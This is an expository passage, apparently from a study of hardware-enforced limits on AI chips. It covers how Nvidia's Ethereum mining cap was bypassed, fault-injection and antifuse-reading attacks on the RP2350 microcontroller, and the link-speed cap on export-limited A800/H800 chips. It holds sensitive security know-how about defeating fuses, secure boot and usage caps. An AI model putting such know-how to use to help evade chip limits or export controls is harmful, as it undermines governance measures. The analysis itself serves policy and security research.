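### The cap on Ethereum mining

Nvidia's mining cap was a usage limit, since it depended on what the card was doing. In 2021 people earned the cryptocurrency Ethereum by "mining", which meant computing huge numbers of hashes, or short fingerprints of data. GPUs were good at this, so when the price of Ethereum soared, miners competed with gamers for graphics cards and shops ran out.

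In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) announced that Nvidia had designed the driver for its new GeForce RTX 3060 to detect specific attributes of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the mining speed by about half. Miners who wanted full speed could buy a separate line of cards without display outputs.

Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*, explains that Ethereum mining is easy to tell apart from games, and even from other heavy computation, because it consists almost entirely of fetching data from random places in memory. Smith had not seen the mining cap slow down anything else on the RTX 3060. It is much less clear that a driver could tell a forbidden AI training run from a permitted one, since both would consist of much the same arithmetic.

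Endicott's *Supposedly unhackable RTX 3060 allegedly hacked to improve crypto mining* reports that Nvidia at first ruled out any software hack that would lift the cap. The company then clarified that end users could not take the limiter out of the driver, because of a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's BIOS. Nvidia didn't publish the details, but the phrase suggests that the parts checked one another, so replacing only one of them would not be enough to remove the limiter.

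An RTX 3060 could mine at roughly 40 to 45 million hashes per second (MH/s) without the cap, and at 20 to 25 with it. Two weeks after the card went on sale, pictures from a Facebook group appeared to show RTX 3060s running above 45 MH/s with a modified driver. Endicott warned that the pictures could be fakes, or could have been taken just before the cap took effect. TechRadar's *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* relayed another possibility, that the cards were mining a different coin. The cap didn't cover that coin's algorithm, so in that case nobody had cracked anything.

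In mid-March the cap did fail, because of a driver that Nvidia itself had released for software developers. bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* (2021) summarizes the testers' findings. The Japanese site PC Watch first reported that full-speed mining required a modified driver and a modified BIOS, but the German site Hardwareluxx then found that neither modification was necessary. Nvidia's driver raised the speed from 21.7 to over 41 MH/s on an unmodified card. In a computer with several RTX 3060s, though, only the primary one ran at full speed.

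bit-tech wondered whether Nvidia had freed single cards on purpose while holding back the large mining rigs. Nvidia said otherwise. In HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*, the company explains that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development". It withdrew the driver, but other websites already had copies, and a simple search found them.

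The handshake may have worked as designed and still failed to protect the cap. If it checks only that the driver is a genuine Nvidia product, it would have accepted this driver, which was genuine. Nvidia's engineers presumably needed a way to switch the cap off for testing, and that switch reached the public. Any limit that its maker can lift has a switch like this, and the maker has to keep every copy of it away from customers.

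Nvidia first responded with a new driver that restored the cap on the RTX 3060, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. Owners could still avoid the cap by keeping the old driver. In May 2021 the company therefore began shipping revised RTX 3060s whose BIOS, according to Smith, did not work with drivers below a certain version. This resembles rollback protection, with the minimum version stored on the card and applied to software on the host. Strangely, the leaked driver had a higher version number than the minimum Smith gives for the other new cards. If the driver failed on those cards, something besides the version check must have stopped it.

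Nvidia also extended the cap to the RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti, under the label "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR. Wuebbling wrote in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that this applied only to newly made cards, not to cards people already owned. The top model, the RTX 3090, never got the cap. Smith explains that its high price already made it a relatively poor investment for miners.

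The revised version lasted longer, but miners got around it in stages:

| Date | What happened | Ethereum speed, as a share of full speed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Nvidia launched the RTX 3060 with the cap | About 50% |
| March 2021 | Nvidia's development driver lifted the cap | 100%, on the primary card only |
| May 2021 | Nvidia shipped revised and LHR cards | About 50% |
| August 2021 | Mining software partly bypassed the cap | About 70% |
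| May 2022 | NiceHash fully bypassed most versions | 100% |
| Later in May 2022 | NiceHash partly bypassed the last version | About 90% |

TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022) dates the 70% bypass to August 2021 and attributes it to NiceHash, a company that makes mining software. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* credits it to a rival program. To use the rest of the card's power, miners had to mine a second cryptocurrency at the same time.

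According to PC Gamer, the hacking group Lapsus$ threatened in early 2022 to publish a bypass unless Nvidia met its terms. It apparently never did, and the full bypass came from NiceHash on May 8. Mann's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* gives the company's own estimates, including about 50 MH/s for the RTX 3060 and 98 MH/s for the 10 GB RTX 3080. The Polish site Benchmark.pl supported the general claim with its own test, measuring 117 MH/s on an RTX 3080 Ti, up from the 85 to 88 MH/s that miners had managed before. But PC Gamer also reports mixed results from online commenters, a couple of whom said their RTX 3060s had not improved.

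The bypass worked only under Windows and only for Ethereum's algorithm. It did not work on the RTX 3050 or the 12 GB RTX 3080, which had the third version of the cap. A few weeks later, NiceHash unlocked both to around 90%, as Club386's *NiceHash LHRv3 unlock sets free GeForce RTX 3050 and RTX 3080 12GB* reported. Vortez's *NVIDIA's RTX 30-Series Anti-Crypto Efforts Now Almost Totally Undermined* counted all three versions as partly or fully circumvented about fifteen months after the RTX 3060's launch.

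NiceHash didn't reveal its method, and Mann assumes that it wanted to prevent Nvidia from fixing the hole. Without knowing the method, we can't tell which part of the handshake failed, if any did. The software may have caused the detector to misidentify what the card was doing, without touching the handshake.

The cap was of some use to Nvidia, which had only set out to make the cards less attractive to miners. For about a year after the May 2021 redesign, an LHR card earned at least a quarter less from mining Ethereum than an uncapped one would have, and a year is a long time in the life of a gaming card. A government trying to keep a chip below a fixed threshold would find it harder to accept a cap that let the chip reach 70% of full speed, and much harder to accept one that stopped working worldwide in a single day.

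### Soldering and downloading

The methods of removing these limits differed mainly in how much money and work each additional card required. At the $430 per card that Tom's Hardware gave for parts, doubling the memory of 1,000 RTX 4090s would cost $430,000, plus the cards and labor, and each card would take about as much work as the first. NiceHash had to find its bypass only once, and after that each additional miner just had to download the software.

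Downloading unlocking software was risky because, as PC Gamer noted, criminals disguised malware as these programs. That risk might deter a cautious gamer, but it wouldn't deter a company with its own security staff, which could test a program on one machine before installing it on thousands.

The physical work needed on each card deters people less when the modified card is worth more. Few people would risk an expensive gaming card to get a few extra driver features, but Chinese workshops do build 48 GB cards, which sell for well over $1,000 more than their parts cost. Rebuilding the board around a chip is far cheaper than editing the chip itself. Ansari's argument that nobody could economically alter thousands of chips one at a time was about edits inside the chip.

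The barrier can also disappear later. Converting an early GeForce required soldering until a patched driver achieved much the same result, and on the GeForce FX a soft strap could be used in place of the resistors. In both cases the resistors were just as hard to move as before, but they stopped protecting the limit once somebody found software, on the host or in the BIOS, that could override them.

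This evidence doesn't give a success rate. People who convert a card are more likely to write a guide than people who ruin one, so the forums must contain far more successes than failures. The forums also don't show how many limits people tried to remove and gave up on. The mining cap is better documented, because testers at several websites could measure the same cards.

Consumer cards are also an imperfect guide to data-center chips. The H100 checks its firmware against keys in its fuses, whereas a GeForce FX accepted any BIOS its owner installed. Nvidia limited the A800 and H800 to meet a government's export rules rather than to sell similar chips at different prices. But a data-center chip costs many times as much as a gaming card, and may attract attackers with far more money than gnif.

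The owners and workshops in these cases changed the resistors, the memory chips, the board, the BIOS or the driver. As far as anyone has reported, none of them reversed a programmed fuse or switched a disabled core back on.

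## Laboratory attacks on one-time-programmable memory

In late 2024 the engineer Aedan Cullen switched disabled processor cores back on in the RP2350, a microcontroller that costs about a dollar, without reversing any fuses. Its maker, Raspberry Pi, had offered a prize to anyone who could break the chip's security. Several teams attacked the same chip in the same configuration, and Raspberry Pi confirmed and published the results. *Security Highlight* (2025), from Keysight, a company that tests chips for their makers, calls such openness rare in the industry.

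### A prize for one secret

The RP2350 stores its permanent settings and keys in antifuses. An undated Raspberry Pi brochure calls this memory "tamper-proof" and says nobody can modify the data once it is programmed. The challenge undermined the claim that the memory is tamper-proof, but the claim that nobody can modify the data mostly held up.

Raspberry Pi's *Can you hack our new chip?* announced the contest in August 2024, with $10,000 for the first person to extract a secret from the OTP memory within 30 days. The secret was a 128-bit number, far too long to guess. In the official rules, Raspberry Pi asked contestants to get past secure boot, run unsigned code on the chip, and use that code to read the secret.

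Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) lists the chip's security settings, which that security laboratory copied for a later attack. Secure boot was on, and a fuse setting had permanently disabled the debugging connection, through which an engineer can inspect and control a processor. Glitch detectors, circuits that halt the chip when they detect a disturbance in its power supply, were at their highest sensitivity. At every start-up, the signed firmware also locked, until the next reset, the part of the memory that held the secret.

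Contestants had help from Raspberry Pi, which published the chip's boot code, and from the security firm Hextree, which built a test board that gave them easy access to the chip's power supply.

Nobody won in the first month. Raspberry Pi's *30,000 badges and still no hack?* announced a doubled prize of $20,000 and extended the deadline to the end of the year. The company had helped make the badges, which were electronic and contained the chip, for a hacker conference. A few weeks without a successful attack after a launch may just mean that few people have tried, although the title makes it sound as if 30,000 had tried and failed. One reader commented that they hadn't wanted to make irreversible changes to their badge and had only just managed to buy another board.

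### Four winners and a commissioned fifth

In January 2025, Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* announced four valid entries in the company's hacking contest, all of which required physical access to the chip. The company had offered a single prize but paid each winner the full $20,000. It had also commissioned Hextree to test the chip outside the contest, and Hextree found a fifth attack.

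Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *USENIX WOOT’25 Artifact Appendix*, list the kind of equipment that each attack needed. The cost estimates come from Keysight:

| Attacker | Outcome | Equipment | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Disabled cores and debugging came back | Voltage fault injection, modified chip | Well under $1,000 |
| Marius Muench | Unsigned code ran | Voltage fault injection | Fairly cheap, no figure |
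| Kévin Courdesses | Unsigned firmware passed the signature check | Laser fault injection, modified chip | Under €1,000 |
| IOActive | Antifuse bits read directly, in pairs | Focused ion beam | $400 to $600 an hour |
| Hextree | A lock on the OTP memory failed to take effect | Electromagnetic fault injection | None given |

The low figures cover equipment but not the attackers' time. Muench told Raspberry Pi that the work took several months and involved many dead ends. Courdesses built the laser system from scratch.

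Cullen's result is the closest to what someone limiting an AI accelerator would worry about. The RP2350 has four cores, two Arm and two RISC-V, and can use only two at a time. The challenge configuration turned the RISC-V cores off for good. Tom's Hardware's *Raspberry Pi's RP2350 Hacking Challenge results announced* rightly puts "permanently disabled" in quotation marks, because after Cullen's attack the chip started up on those cores with debugging open. The attack also turned off the Arm cores, so Cullen had the same number of working cores as before.

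Muench got past the boot code's defenses against faults. This doesn't mean that Raspberry Pi's programmers were careless, since simulations often find about as many exploitable faults in a short piece of code as it has lines, according to Keysight.

IOActive, a security company, won without running unsigned code, even though the rules asked for it. Its team read the antifuses with a focused ion beam, which engineers normally use to find out why a chip has failed. Raspberry Pi accepted the entry but said that IOActive had only "(almost)" demonstrated extracting the data. The problem is that each measurement gives the OR of two neighboring bits, so only a result of 0 is unambiguous. If the bits were random, about a quarter of the pairs would give 0.

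An attacker may do better than that against real products. In *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues at IOActive (2025) expect many manufacturers to store a single key and leave the neighboring bits blank, in which case the OR of a key bit and its blank neighbor is the key bit itself.

Before this attack, antifuses had an excellent reputation for security. The team estimated that cutting out and imaging the bits of a 256-bit key one at a time would have cost more than half a million dollars. The new technique takes a day of preparation and a few hours on a machine that universities rent for around $200 an hour, or about twice that with an operator. IOActive's *Novel Invasive Attack on One-Time-Programmable Antifuse Memory* (2025) estimates one to two days of work per target chip, after a week or two of practice on others.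 Keysight assumes several days per chip. Even at its top rate, three eight-hour days would cost $14,400.

### What Raspberry Pi fixed

Raspberry Pi admitted that it had overestimated its glitch detectors and the difficulty of injecting several faults reliably or building a laser system. On existing chips, customers could block the attacks by Muench and Hextree by programming more fuses to turn off the features involved, though blocking Hextree's also meant giving up firmware updates over USB. They had no such remedy for the attacks by Cullen and Courdesses.

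In July 2025 Raspberry Pi released a revised chip, the A4. According to the company's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*, new boot code and changes to the circuitry around the OTP memory fix all four fault-injection attacks. The company stopped making the original version and withdrew the unsold stock. Chips already sold kept the old boot code, and by then the company had sold over half a million of its own RP2350 boards.

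The A4 doesn't stop IOActive's attack, because the weakness is in the antifuse array itself. In the interim, Raspberry Pi advised storing the opposite of each key bit next to it, so that an attacker reads every pair as 1. IOActive thinks an attacker could probably get around this with more work, but hasn't tested it.

The company also launched a second $20,000 challenge, which targeted the code that decrypts firmware rather than the fuses. It asked for a side-channel attack, which infers a secret from measurements such as a chip's power consumption. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* reported no winner after almost six months. The company then removed some of the code's defenses to make the task easier and extended the deadline to October 31, 2026. One reader thought the prize was far too small to attract anyone capable of winning it.

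In September 2026, Ledger Donjon reported that it had restored debugging on the revised chip, an A4 whose fuses were set to disable debugging permanently, and had then read a secret from the OTP memory. The attack required physical access, destructive preparation of the chip and about $250,000 of laboratory equipment. Cullen had achieved much the same on the original chip with less than $1,000 of equipment, so the revision may have made the attack far more expensive. But the $250,000 figure comes from one well-equipped laboratory, and others may find a cheaper method.

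### Reading, misreading and restoring a bit

Headlines about "hacked fuses" can refer to very different attacks. An attacker may read a secret from OTP memory, make the chip ignore or misread a fuse during a single start-up, or return a programmed bit to its blank state.

| Achievement | Shown on the RP2350? | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a secret | Yes, though IOActive's direct reading left some bits ambiguous | For as long as the secret is in use |
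| Making the chip ignore or misread a fuse | Yes, by Cullen, Hextree and Ledger Donjon | Until the next reset |
| Restoring a programmed bit | No | It would be permanent |

Cullen's attack changes the value that the chip takes in when it reads its fuses at start-up. The fuses still hold the original configuration, and an undisturbed restart brings it back. Published accounts sometimes fail to distinguish changing the fuses from changing what the chip reads from them. Raspberry Pi, for example, writes that the attack lets someone "overwrite security-critical configuration data", which sounds like changing the fuses.

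To protect against faulty bits, the RP2350 stores each critical flag in eight places and decides its value by a three-of-eight vote, according to Ledger Donjon. This helps much less when an attacker disturbs the read itself or interferes after the vote.

According to the RP2350's datasheet, trusted firmware can write to a register to fully override the fuse that disables debugging. Ledger Donjon exploited this design to trigger the same override without the firmware authorizing it. The fuse was intact and the chip had read it correctly, but another setting took precedence.

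Muench and Courdesses got unsigned code to run with a single fault at the right moment, without needing to change how the chip read any fuse. Secure boot was still on, and the fuses still identified the right signing key.

Nobody in the contest returned a programmed bit to its blank state. One accident hints that programming a blank bit is much easier. While preparing samples, Zonenberg and colleagues tried a technique that turned every antifuse in the array to 1, which wiped out the stored data by programming the blank bits.

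Hextree's attack came closest to changing the memory's contents. It allowed both reading and writing where the chip's configuration forbade both. An attacker could still program only blank bits, but could permanently set any that loosen a restriction, such as the Caliptra fuse that turns off rollback protection.

Causing a misreading at just one start-up can be very useful to an attacker, because the effect can last until the next restart and a server may run for weeks or months without one. Keysight also warns that someone could build the two voltage attacks into a "modchip", a small add-on chip that repeats the fault automatically, and that modchips typically cost under $100. The fuses would still hold their original values, but that would matter little to an owner with a modchip.

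### Why a secret key is more exposed than a number

Suppose that fuses set the maximum speed of an accelerator's links. The maker probably publishes that speed in the product's specifications, so an attacker who spent thousands of dollars reading it from the fuses would destroy the chip and learn nothing new. To benefit, the attacker has to make the chip work with a different value.

A lock based on a secret is different because anyone who knows the secret may be able to open it. If every accelerator of one model contained the same secret key and accepted unlock codes computed from it, an attacker who read the key from one chip could unlock all of them, and losing that chip would be a trivial expense. IOActive sees substantial additional risk for products that share a secret, but no significant additional risk where each device has its own.

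Some danger remains even when each chip has its own key. Somebody who extracted an H100's private key could sign false attestation reports in that chip's name, even if the chip no longer worked. Nvidia could revoke the certificate, but it would first have to discover the theft. A stolen identity would probably attract attention if thousands of machines used it at once.

TEE.fail showed in 2025 that an attacker with physical access to a server's memory could, without reading a fuse, undermine the attestation used with Nvidia's confidential computing.

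The safest data to keep in a fuse is data that an attacker gains nothing by reading. The public key in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* is an example, since it can check a license but not create one. Zonenberg and colleagues similarly recommend per-device keys or public-key cryptography, so that no chip has to hold a valuable, long-lived secret.

Reading the RP2350's fuses doesn't by itself defeat secure boot, because an attacker who knows the public key's fingerprint still can't sign firmware. Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Security through Transparency*, nevertheless describe all five attacks as breaking the chip's "secure boot guarantees". Zonenberg also co-wrote that paper, but the IOActive team states in its own paper that its technique is "not a secure boot bypass". The narrower description is more useful here, because a thief who wants a decryption key and an owner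 who wants a faster chip need different attacks.

Public keys and published limits contain no secrets to steal, but they are still vulnerable to faults. A fault can bypass a limit by making the chip misread it or accept a license without properly checking the signature.

### From a one-dollar chip to an accelerator

The RP2350 has an area of about 5.5 square millimeters and is made on TSMC's 40-nanometer process (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025, *RP2350 Hacking Challenge*). An H100 is about 150 times larger, and its transistors are much smaller and more densely packed. The contest's evidence carries over to the H100 better for some attacks than for others.

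IOActive has tested its reading technique on only one antifuse design and one manufacturing process. It considers other 40-nanometer products with the same memory highly likely to be vulnerable and expects the technique to work on antifuses more generally. Smaller features would presumably make the bits harder to image. A large chip may hide the memory less well than expected, because the memory's regular pattern makes it easy to recognize, as Zonenberg and colleagues note.

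An accelerator may store its keys in fuses rather than antifuses, but fuses are not obviously safer. Programming a fuse usually leaves a gap or a damaged strip that an electron microscope can show, while a modern antifuse changes in a layer too thin for the microscope to see. According to Zonenberg and colleagues, one well-known testing firm used to assume that attackers could easily read fuses but not antifuses. IOActive's result removed much of that distinction by showing that antifuses are less secure than people had thought.

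Fault injection depends less on chip size. The attacker exploits how boot code and start-up circuits respond to an error, and large accelerators also have to read fuses and check signatures. Keysight describes the moment when a chip copies its fuses as a common target. Fault injection has also worked against specialized security chips. Tropic Square's *TROPIC01 Security Advisory* (2026) confirms that Ledger Donjon used a laser to bypass the signature check on Tropic Square's chip, though only under highly specific laboratory conditions.

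Nvidia's documents give little reason to assume that an H100 would have done better in a contest like this one, because Nvidia puts sophisticated physical attacks out of scope. Its countermeasures against fault injection may well be better than the RP2350's, but Raspberry Pi overrated its own countermeasures until outsiders tested them.

The contestants also had advantages that an attacker of an H100 would lack. They could study the boot code, and each RP2350 they ruined cost them a dollar. Nvidia's system is proprietary and hard to inspect, and ruining an accelerator is expensive. Fault injection takes trial and error, so these obstacles make it much harder, but they don't rule it out for a company or state that owns thousands of accelerators and would gain a great deal from unlocking them.

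Expensive laboratory attacks work well for stealing a shared key but poorly for raising a fixed ceiling across a data center. Equipment costing $250,000 comes to only $250 per chip across 1,000 accelerators, but somebody would have to prepare every chip without destroying it and repeat the attack whenever one restarted. A cheap voltage fault that an add-on chip can repeat by itself is more worrying for a fixed ceiling. The RP2350 was vulnerable to such an attack until Raspberry Pi revised it, and nobody has published an equivalent contest for an AI accelerator.

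## Export-limited AI chips as a test of fixed limits

For about a year, Nvidia sold Chinese customers data-center GPUs with a fixed limit on the speed of their links to other chips, which it had added to comply with US export law. The A800 was a limited version of the A100, an AI accelerator from 2020, and the H800 was a similar version of the H100. Nobody has credibly reported removing the limit from either chip. In October 2023 the US government nevertheless began requiring a license to sell them to China, because it had concluded that such chips were nearly as useful for training AI models as the ones it had already restricted.

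### The "programmable" wording

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) issued the original rule in October 2022. Exporting a chip to China required a license if the chip reached both of two thresholds, and the agency would normally refuse the license.

For one threshold, the exporter multiplied the chip's arithmetic speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation and compared the product with 4,800. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Chips usually work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the length puts the different speeds on a common scale. If a chip had several scores, the highest counted. The rule used the ordinary "dense" speed, not the faster speed that makers also advertise for "sparse" data, where the chip can skip many of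 the zeros.

The other threshold was a total transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) across all the chip's connections, counting both directions but excluding traffic to the chip's own working memory. If memory traffic had counted, slowing the links could not have brought an H100 under the threshold, because according to Nvidia the chip can exchange 3,350 GB/s with its memory.

A maker could therefore avoid the license requirement by lowering either number. Nvidia lowered the transfer rate, which had very little effect on customers who ran each job on a single GPU but a larger effect on those who spread a job over hundreds.

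The rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the higher transfer rate, so a chip that software could raise to 600 GB/s counted as a 600 GB/s chip. Without the words about programming, Nvidia could have shipped an ordinary A100 limited to 400 GB/s by a driver setting, which customers could have raised as soon as the chips arrived.

The wording applied less clearly to a limit in signed firmware, because the rule did not specify who had to be able to do the programming. On a literal reading, a cap that Nvidia could lift with an update would not have been enough. But the wording did not require fuses or any particular level of tamper resistance, so a limit that someone could remove only with a soldering iron might well have passed.

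The agency also put surprising trust in manufacturers when determining a chip's transfer rate. In a technical note, it told exporters to assume "the highest value the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure". This is a sensible way to classify thousands of products without testing each one, but a brochure doesn't show whether somebody could reprogram the chip, and the rule included no test for this.

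### From 600 and 900 GB/s to 400

The A100's links run at 600 GB/s, exactly the threshold. The A800's run at 400 GB/s, according to a specification posted by a Chinese distributor and reported in eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*. Nvidia's datasheet for a later workstation version of the A800 gives the same figure.

TweakTown's *Performance for NVIDIA's cutdown A800 GPU for the Chinese market revealed* repeated a claim that the A800 ran at roughly 70% of the A100's speed. This may be a garbled account of the A800's slower links, which run at 400 GB/s, or 67% of the A100's 600 GB/s. There is no good evidence that Nvidia slowed the A800's AI arithmetic.

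The published transfer rates for the H800 are less consistent. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800* relayed a Reuters report that Nvidia had cut the rate by about half, and put the result at around 300 GB/s. Nvidia declined to disclose the exact differences. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) work at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that owned about two thousand H800s. Their paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, reports that the links of the H800s they used ran at 400 GB/s, down from 900.

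Most of the conflict comes from treating two models of the H100 as one. The SXM model is a module for servers with several closely linked GPUs, and the PCIe model is a card that fits an ordinary slot. Some sources also give the rate in one direction only, which halves the number.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 900 GB/s | H100 SXM, both directions |
| 600 GB/s | H100 PCIe, both directions |
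| 400 GB/s | H800 SXM, both directions |
| 200 GB/s | H800 SXM, one direction |
| About 160 GB/s | H800 SXM, one direction, as achieved in practice |
| Around 300 GB/s | An early press figure, equal to half of the PCIe model's 600 |

DeepSeek's figure is more reliable for the SXM model because the company's engineers had to make the links work. The 300 GB/s figure looks like a journalist halved 600 GB/s, and it does not establish that Nvidia ever sold an H800 with that speed.

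HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* raises the possibility that Nvidia went as low as 400 GB/s to save a 500 GB/s model for the following year. For the H800, the export rule itself may explain the choice, because it counted the combined bandwidth of all a chip's connections. The H100 has another 128 GB/s to its host computer. If the H800 kept that connection, its total was 528 GB/s, and 500 GB/s links would have raised it to 628 GB/s, which is over the threshold.

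DeepSeek's engineers also mention that Nvidia reduced the H800's speed on 64-bit numbers. Scientific simulations need that precision, but AI training mostly uses much shorter numbers, so the slower links were the limit that mattered to DeepSeek.

### What is known about the lock

Nvidia has published almost nothing about how it fixed the cap in place. A spokesperson told Reuters that the A800 met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it", wording that closely follows the rule. AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* also quotes the company as saying that the A800's hardware "ensures that it always meets" the test. Nvidia did not mention fuses, firmware or the wiring of the package that holds the chip in either statement.

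Nvidia may have switched off whole links and left the rest at full speed. The A100 has twelve links of 50 GB/s each and the H100 SXM has eighteen, and eight such links would give the capped 400 GB/s in both cases. Even if Nvidia did this, outsiders can't tell whether fuses, firmware or missing connections keep the other links off, so they can't tell how well the cap would resist altered firmware.

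HotHardware guessed that Nvidia had used something like its Ethereum mining limiter, but a constant cap on link speed does not require that limiter's mining detector.

A later product offers weak evidence about whether Nvidia could easily lift the cap. After the government had restricted the A800, Nvidia began selling the workstation version in North America, according to CRN's *Nvidia Revs North American Channel To Sell Workstation Version*. American buyers could legally have had full-speed links, yet the datasheet still lists 400 GB/s. Perhaps Nvidia had no easy way to lift the cap, or it may have preferred to leave a cheaper product slower than an expensive one, as it had done with gaming cards for twenty years.

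There is no credible report of anyone raising the link speed of an A800 or H800, though the Taiwanese website KOCPC reports that researchers lifted performance limits on a different Nvidia card. Nvidia's assurance is weak evidence by itself, since the company was just as confident about the RTX 3060's mining limiter.

DeepSeek's experience is better evidence. The company had skilled engineers, many H800s and an obvious reason to want faster links. In 2025 its engineers still described the 400 GB/s cap as a hardware limit, and they had put great effort into designing around it. If an easy way to remove the cap in software had been circulating in China, they would probably have known about it.

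The lack of reports of unlocked H800s is weaker evidence that the cap held than it would be for a gaming card. A Chinese company that had unlocked its H800s would have good reason to keep quiet, because publicity might persuade the US government that the chips had been "programmable". The cap probably held, but nobody has shown how hard it would have been to bypass.

### Training around slow links

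A cap can stay in place and still do little to limit the people it was meant to restrict. DeepSeek's engineers, for example, left the link speed unchanged but reduced how much their work depended on it.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek trained V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, on 2,048 H800s in servers of eight. Within each server, the GPUs exchanged data over NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs, which Nvidia had slowed for the export version. Between servers, they used an InfiniBand network that gave each GPU 50 GB/s. Counting one direction, NVLink is about four times as fast as that network on an H800 and would be nine times as fast on an H100 SXM.

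V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and each token (a word or piece of a word) passes through only eight of them, plus one that every token uses, so the model uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token. This saves a great deal of arithmetic, but the experts in a layer are spread over 64 GPUs in eight servers, so each token's data has to travel to the GPUs that hold its experts, and the results have to travel back.

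This seems a poor choice for anyone with slow links. Communication between servers would have taken about as long as the computation itself, according to the technical report, so DeepSeek combined several methods to deal with it.

DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, sends the data for one batch of tokens while the GPUs compute on another. If computing and communicating each take one second, doing them together takes about one second instead of two. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the main exchanges between GPUs take place entirely during computation, so they add no time.

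DeepSeek restricted the model to experts in at most four servers for each token. Without this limit, a token's eight experts could be in eight different servers, and its data would have to cross the network eight times. With the limit, the data crosses the network at most four times, once per server, and NVLink then passes it to the right GPUs inside. This halves the worst-case network traffic. The limit changes the model itself as well as the scheduling, because it restricts which experts the model may choose.

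The data travels to the experts as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. The results come back at 16 bits because the engineers needed the accuracy, so each value takes three bytes for the round trip instead of four.

**Avoiding the most bandwidth-heavy method.** In tensor parallelism, several GPUs share a single step of the calculation and constantly exchange partial results. Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek avoided it during training because it was inefficient over the slowed NVLink. Tensor parallelism is usually used to spread a model's memory needs over several GPUs, so without it they had to save memory in other ways, such as recalculating some intermediate results when needed.

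To use these methods, DeepSeek devoted 20 of each H800's 132 processing units, about 15%, to moving data, and it needed engineers who could write unusually low-level GPU code. The design still had some slack, since according to the technical report each token could have used up to 13 experts, rather than eight, with the same communication overhead.

Not all of this work resulted from the export cap. Much of it dealt with the InfiniBand network, which Nvidia had not slowed and which would also have been a bottleneck for a company with H100s. Some of the processing units would also have been busy moving data on an H100. Of their design decisions, DeepSeek's engineers tie avoiding tensor parallelism most directly to the slower NVLink.

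Slow links may matter more once a model is answering users, who notice how quickly the text appears. Zhao and colleagues calculated that a system like V3 could produce at most about 67 tokens per second for one user over InfiniBand, but about 1,200 on a newer Nvidia system that joins 72 GPUs at 900 GB/s in each direction. They stress that the higher figure is theoretical. The comparison is also between a network and a much newer machine, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the H800's cap. It does suggest that the same limit on links can affect some uses of a chip much more than others.

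### Training with very little communication

Other researchers have reduced communication much further than DeepSeek did. In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which each group of chips trains its own copy of a model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their changes. Ordinary training across many chips combines changes after every step. With eight groups, DiLoCo produced a model about as good as one trained the ordinary way, with 500 times less communication between groups.

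The models in that test had at most 400 million parameters, less than a thousandth of V3's total. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train a model with 10 billion parameters on machines on three continents, connected over the internet. This was a much harder test of the method, though the model was still far smaller than V3.

These results matter less for a cap like the A800's than the factor of 500 suggests. Every group has to hold and train a complete copy of the model. If the model is too big for one GPU, the GPUs within a group still have to exchange data at nearly every step, over the same links that the A800's cap applied to. DiLoCo mainly weakens limits on traffic between servers or data centers. It is therefore a more serious problem for proposals that would allow fast communication only within small approved groups of chips, since each group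 could train its own copy and exchange changes slowly with the others.

### What one training run can show

V3 was one of the strongest freely downloadable models when DeepSeek released it in December 2024. This shows that a cap of 400 GB/s did not make it impossible to train such a model.

To measure how much the cap on the H800's link speed slowed DeepSeek down, someone would have to train the same model on H800s and H100s, with software carefully tuned for each. Nobody has published such a comparison. Even that would miss part of the cap's effect, because with faster links DeepSeek might have chosen a different design or finished the engineering months earlier.

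The technical report puts the full training at 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days on 2,048 chips. If the cap made the run take 25% longer than it would have on H100s, the run would have taken about 45 days without the cap, a difference of less than two weeks. DeepSeek could also have made up the difference by using a quarter more chips, if it could get them and they kept working as efficiently together. The 25% is invented, and the true figure could be much lower because the engineers overlapped communication with computation so thoroughly.

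The supply of chips may have limited the cluster's size more than the network did. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could in theory have connected 16,384 GPUs, but that policy and regulatory constraints held them to just over two thousand, about an eighth as many.

DeepSeek is also an unusual case. A team that failed to train a good model on H800s would have been much less likely to publish a detailed paper, so the public record can't show how many Chinese companies struggled with these chips. DeepSeek might also have adopted many of the same methods even with H100s, because they save money.

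### The 2023 change

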